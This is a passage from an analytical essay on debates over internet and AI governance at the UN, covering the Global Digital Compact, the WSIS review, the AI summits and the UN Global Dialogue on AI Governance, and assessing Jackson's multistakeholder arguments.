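Even so, Jackson overstated the case. A government can test whether a model helps people build weapons without first settling what data companies may collect, and the bills on advanced AI that members of Congress proposed in 2026 would let it do so. Her condition is much more persuasive for lending, hiring and insurance, where the systems use personal records and the harm often begins with what those records contain.

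## United Nations negotiations on who makes the rules

In 2023, Jackson commented on rules written by American and European lawmakers. By the spring of 2024, she was working on an older dispute over how much say governments negotiating at the United Nations should have in the rules for the internet.

### The dispute over the Global Digital Compact

The dispute goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on the internet and development that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Many countries objected that the US government still oversaw ICANN, which manages the domain name system, and wanted a larger role for the UN. The United States and Europe wanted to keep engineers, companies and civil society involved. Komaitis told Hendrix on the podcast that the compromise was the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting where all these groups discuss policy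 but do not make binding decisions. The United States later gave up its oversight of ICANN, which is still based in California.

Internet specialists expected the argument to resume in 2025, when the twenty-year review of WSIS was due, but the Global Digital Compact brought it forward. According to Komaitis, the G77 and China came to the talks in New York with a common position based on sovereignty and state control, which included a bigger UN role in managing domain names. The United States and Western European governments resisted, and he could not see how the two sides would compromise.

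Komaitis was not a neutral observer, having urged negotiators in March 2024 not to disrupt the collaboration that built the internet (*Second Statement of Konstantinos Komaitis to the United Nations*, Komaitis, 2024). Thibaut said that some of the G77's language was almost copied from Chinese official statements. But Puyosa's account makes these governments look much less like followers of Beijing, since they may have borrowed China's wording to ask for things they already wanted. She said that Latin American governments had defended national jurisdiction over resources for about twenty-five years, and that African governments valued the UN because they saw the internet mainly as a matter of development and infrastructure.

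Thibaut did not think China necessarily wanted to abolish the multistakeholder bodies, since it would gain enough if the UN drew attention, money and staff away from them. This danger is more plausible than the total state control Jackson warned about, though it is harder to rally people against.

On May 21, Jackson moderated a public discussion with the American envoy for digital freedom and Denmark's tech ambassador about the talks. In its unsigned announcement, the Atlantic Council accused authoritarian states of exploiting the Compact but also acknowledged other countries' "genuine frustrations" with poor connectivity and with the concentration of power in the United States and Europe.

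### Jackson's remarks in Geneva

Six days later, Jackson spoke at the WSIS Forum in Geneva, in a session on connecting people who are still offline. DFRLab's *Remarks at the International Telecommunication Union’s World Summit on the Information Society* contains her speech and a written submission. The other speakers included officials from Gabon, Colombia and Burkina Faso, and an Iranian deputy minister. Jackson named Iran among the governments that restrict the internet most severely.

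Jackson argued that a connection is worth little unless people can use it to speak, organise and do business freely. In the written version she added that it would be a mistake to treat connecting people as "a values-neutral endeavor". If a government brought mobile coverage to a remote district but blocked news sites and read private messages, the district would count as connected in national statistics, but by Jackson's standard its residents would have gained much less.

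Her figures on access came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. About 5.5 billion people were online and 33 percent of the world was not, and offline women outnumbered offline men by 17 percent. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) gives newer ITU figures. By 2025, 74 percent of people used the internet, but the share was 94 percent in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income ones. About 71 percent of women and almost 77 percent of men were online, which implies that offline women now outnumber offline men by roughly a quarter. This kind of ratio tends to grow as the offline population shrinks, even while more women get online, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that women's access has worsened.

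Jackson cited an estimate by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on civil liberties, that only 17 percent of internet users lived in countries where they could use the internet freely. The Democracy + Tech Initiative estimated that about 40 percent of the world's population lived under governments that restricted information and expression as a matter of policy. Many people fall into neither group, and Jackson said countless governments, including democratic ones, used similar tactics less systematically, particularly around elections.

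She made five proposals:

1. Communities should decide for themselves what they need from a connection and which rules apply to it.
2. Governments and companies should find new ways to pay for connections in places that are hard to reach.
3. All users should be able to count on their human rights online, especially privacy and data protection.
4. Networks should use open protocols and standards, so that new users join the same internet as everyone else.
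5. Governments should recommit to a distributed internet on which none of them can dictate the rules to the others.

The first and third proposals could conflict if a community chose rules that silenced some of its members. Jackson called human rights the "baseline", so presumably they would prevail, but she did not say who would enforce them.

Jackson concluded that civil society must be "at the center of these processes" but did not say whether that meant seats, votes or money. Yet the Freedom Online Coalition paper she co-wrote in 2022 had described how activists could take part in discussions and still change little.

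The remarks are about the internet, and neither version mentions AI, although Jackson was also in Geneva for the UN's AI for Good Summit. Her warning that the dominance of any single company's or country's technology "inevitably leads to extractive and problematic dynamics" applies easily to AI, but Jackson did not make that connection herself.

### Criticism of the American position

On the podcast in June, Jackson applied the complaint about extraction to American companies as well as Chinese ones. That is why she called American policy at home and abroad "incoherent" and said a user in Senegal has no reason to prefer one country's companies over the other's. She accepted that the difference between them matters to governments, because Chinese companies' work serves Beijing's goals.

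Only the month before, the State Department had tried to connect how the United States governs technology at home with how it acts abroad. Brookie praised this explicit link when introducing the Atlantic Council's *International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), an annotated edition of the department's new strategy. Jackson, who contributed to the edition, evidently thought the link had yet to appear in practice.

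She also thought it natural that G77 governments wanted more say. If you keep putting off a necessary conversation, she said, it eventually happens "in a way that you don't love". But she advised protecting the foundations of the present system before reforming it, which would put off part of that conversation again. In Geneva a few weeks earlier, she had told governments that "change is needed" without asking them to wait.

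The argument for defending the system first is reasonable. If governments gave a UN body control of domain names, they would probably find it hard to take that control back, whereas they could still reform the existing institutions later. But Jackson was asking for patience from countries that had already waited a long time. Komaitis admitted on the same podcast that Western governments had had twenty years to use the multistakeholder model to address developing countries' needs, and had not done it well. A promise of later reform is unlikely to persuade those countries, so it would make more sense to offer them reforms while defending the system.

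### What governments agreed

In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, adopted in September 2024, governments agreed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". They also promised to refrain from internet shutdowns and to develop new ways of financing connections for the 2.6 billion people then offline. Much of this matches what Jackson had asked for in Geneva, though that is no evidence that she influenced it.

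Civil society groups were less satisfied. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, they complained that negotiators made the text vaguer with each revision to secure agreement, and did not ground its aims firmly enough in human rights law. The promise on shutdowns is clear, but the Compact sets no penalty for a government that breaks it.

At the WSIS review in December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further, making the Internet Governance Forum permanent and calling for stable staffing and resources. It acknowledged that developing countries face financial, technical and institutional barriers to taking part, and asked the forum to set up a dialogue among governments that included other groups. Governments still disagreed about state sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, but they adopted the text by consensus and set the next review for 2035.

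The takeover Jackson feared did not happen. Her side's resistance may have prevented it, or the danger may have been smaller than she thought. Either way, the outcome weakens her case for delaying reform, because governments both protected the forum and promised to widen participation in the same document.

### Western power and the appeal of democracy

Hendrix told his guests that many people outside Europe and the United States regard the multistakeholder model as a cover for American power. Komaitis conceded that the dominance of Western companies had contributed to the resentment. Officials in developing countries told him that the biggest firms would not even answer the phone, since they could leave a small market at little cost. But he denied that these companies had captured the model. He said that anyone may take part, and that the community has to find ways to include people who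 are unable to.

This answer is incomplete, because a rights group in Dakar may be free to attend a standards meeting but lack the money, visas and staff to follow the work for years. Komaitis's argument that the alternatives are worse is stronger. In a negotiation between governments, the same group would have to rely on its own government to speak for it, even if that government was blocking its website.

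Puyosa said that telling countries to side with democratic America against authoritarian China "just doesn't make sense" to people who need infrastructure, and that it would persuade nobody outside Europe. She thought China usually delivers what it promises, while Europe and the United States are less able to adapt to what these countries need. Jackson's Geneva remarks partly avoid this mistake by starting from access and affordability. But Jackson offered only "new financing models" on the question of who will pay for the cables, which an African minister choosing between suppliers would want to know.

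Jackson also told the Geneva audience that NETmundial, a meeting in Brazil that April, had affirmed the multistakeholder approach as the only way to make meaningful progress on connectivity. Puyosa said civil society's view prevailed there because governments were less involved. The endorsement is weak evidence that the approach works better than the alternatives, because the meeting was attended mainly by people who already supported it.

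### Whether the model suits AI

The internet's technical bodies have influence because networks need common standards to exchange traffic. An operator that ignores the standards risks cutting off its own customers. AI companies face much less of this pressure. A company with enough computing power can train and sell a model without the agreement of its rivals, its users or any foreign government, and only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models. If a meeting of engineers, activists and officials agreed on rules for those models, the companies could ignore them.

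Jackson did not address this difference, but her colleague later did. *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025) reported on a workshop that the initiative held in Geneva with two partner organisations. Participants observed that the internet's model had developed over decades, while AI governance was taking shape during a rush of investment. Many governments lacked the computing power or expertise to contribute much, and without support their participation might be only symbolic.

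The concentration of AI in a few companies is also a reason to involve outsiders. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Large companies will be heard whichever model governments choose, while a group representing people harmed by a welfare algorithm may not be. As in the internet's model, civil society can help shape the rules and watch how officials apply them. But AI companies are unlikely to govern themselves by consensus as network engineers do, so someone with legal authority has to make them follow the rules, and in practice that means governments.

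Most governments, however, had little part in the early international work on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley in Britain and in Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group. All 29 countries in its Western group had joined at least one.

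The sample exaggerates the exclusion somewhat. Two of the seven initiatives came from the G7 and the G20, which most countries cannot join, and the advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. The body also counted governments, so the figure does not measure the role of civil society. Even so, the figure helps the G77's case, because the main alternative to the UN on AI had been a set of Western-led groups that most African governments did not belong to. Few of those groups resembled the open engineering bodies that Jackson was defending.

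### Civil society at the AI summits

The AI summits became more open after Bletchley, but organisers kept control of the agenda. In *The Global Majority AI Agenda*, Stewart Gloster and Bawa (2024) asked the French hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit for a dedicated Global Majority track. The Atlantic Council had taken part in the forum behind their report. Sarkar (2026), in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, recalls criticism that the hosts invited very few civil society and academic organisations to the official event, and fewer still from the Global Majority.

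India opened the New Delhi summit of February 2026 to the public and put civil society sessions on the main programme. More than ninety countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that endorsed multistakeholder cooperation. But *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that these sessions had little connection to the decisions. Organisers did not admit civil society on the day the prime minister addressed heads of state and company executives, and the declaration did not deal with human rights. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox" because activists get more invitations to speak but are still largely shut out of setting the agenda.

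Sarkar and the four people who wrote the New Delhi assessment work for two organisations that run a joint project on participation in AI governance, so they have an interest in finding that more participation is needed. But they also held a large event around the New Delhi summit and could have presented it as a success, which makes their criticism more credible.

### The UN's own AI dialogue

Governments had meanwhile used the Compact to bring AI into the UN. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces their agreement to create an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". Governments would negotiate how both would work and consult the other stakeholders. The dialogue therefore has multilateral origins but is open to a much wider range of participants.

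The first session took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. If all the delegations came from UN member states, at least 88 of the 118 countries missing from the earlier initiatives must have attended. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the scientific panel presented a report that forty experts had written in three months.

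Civil society had more chance to contribute than Jackson's warnings about the UN might suggest. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it made more written submissions than any other group, and that over half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. It is unclear how much influence the submissions had. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions complained that they had few chances to engage directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. Their modest requests for the next session, including help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, suggest that they were on the margins of the process.

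Aneja and Gupta's more serious objection is that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, so even a perfectly inclusive dialogue would leave the companies free to carry on as before. They also regret the absence of the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies.

That absence partly reversed the positions of 2024, when American diplomats had argued at the UN for a system that included more than governments. Komaitis had already described a similar retreat in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, after the United States skipped the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025. Hendrix reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Leaders from the Global Majority also differed in their views. Bangladesh's prime minister worried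 about a new AI divide, while Nigeria's vice president warned against surrendering his country's technological future to "paranoia".

Guterres nevertheless asked governments in November 2026 to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The second session of the dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Sidgel, who attended the first session for a Nepali digital rights group, writes in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (2026) that he found it useful but thought it gave too little attention to conditions in developing countries. He advises governments of the Global South to form alliances and settle common positions before the New York session. The G77 did this in 2024, which alarmed Jackson's colleagues.
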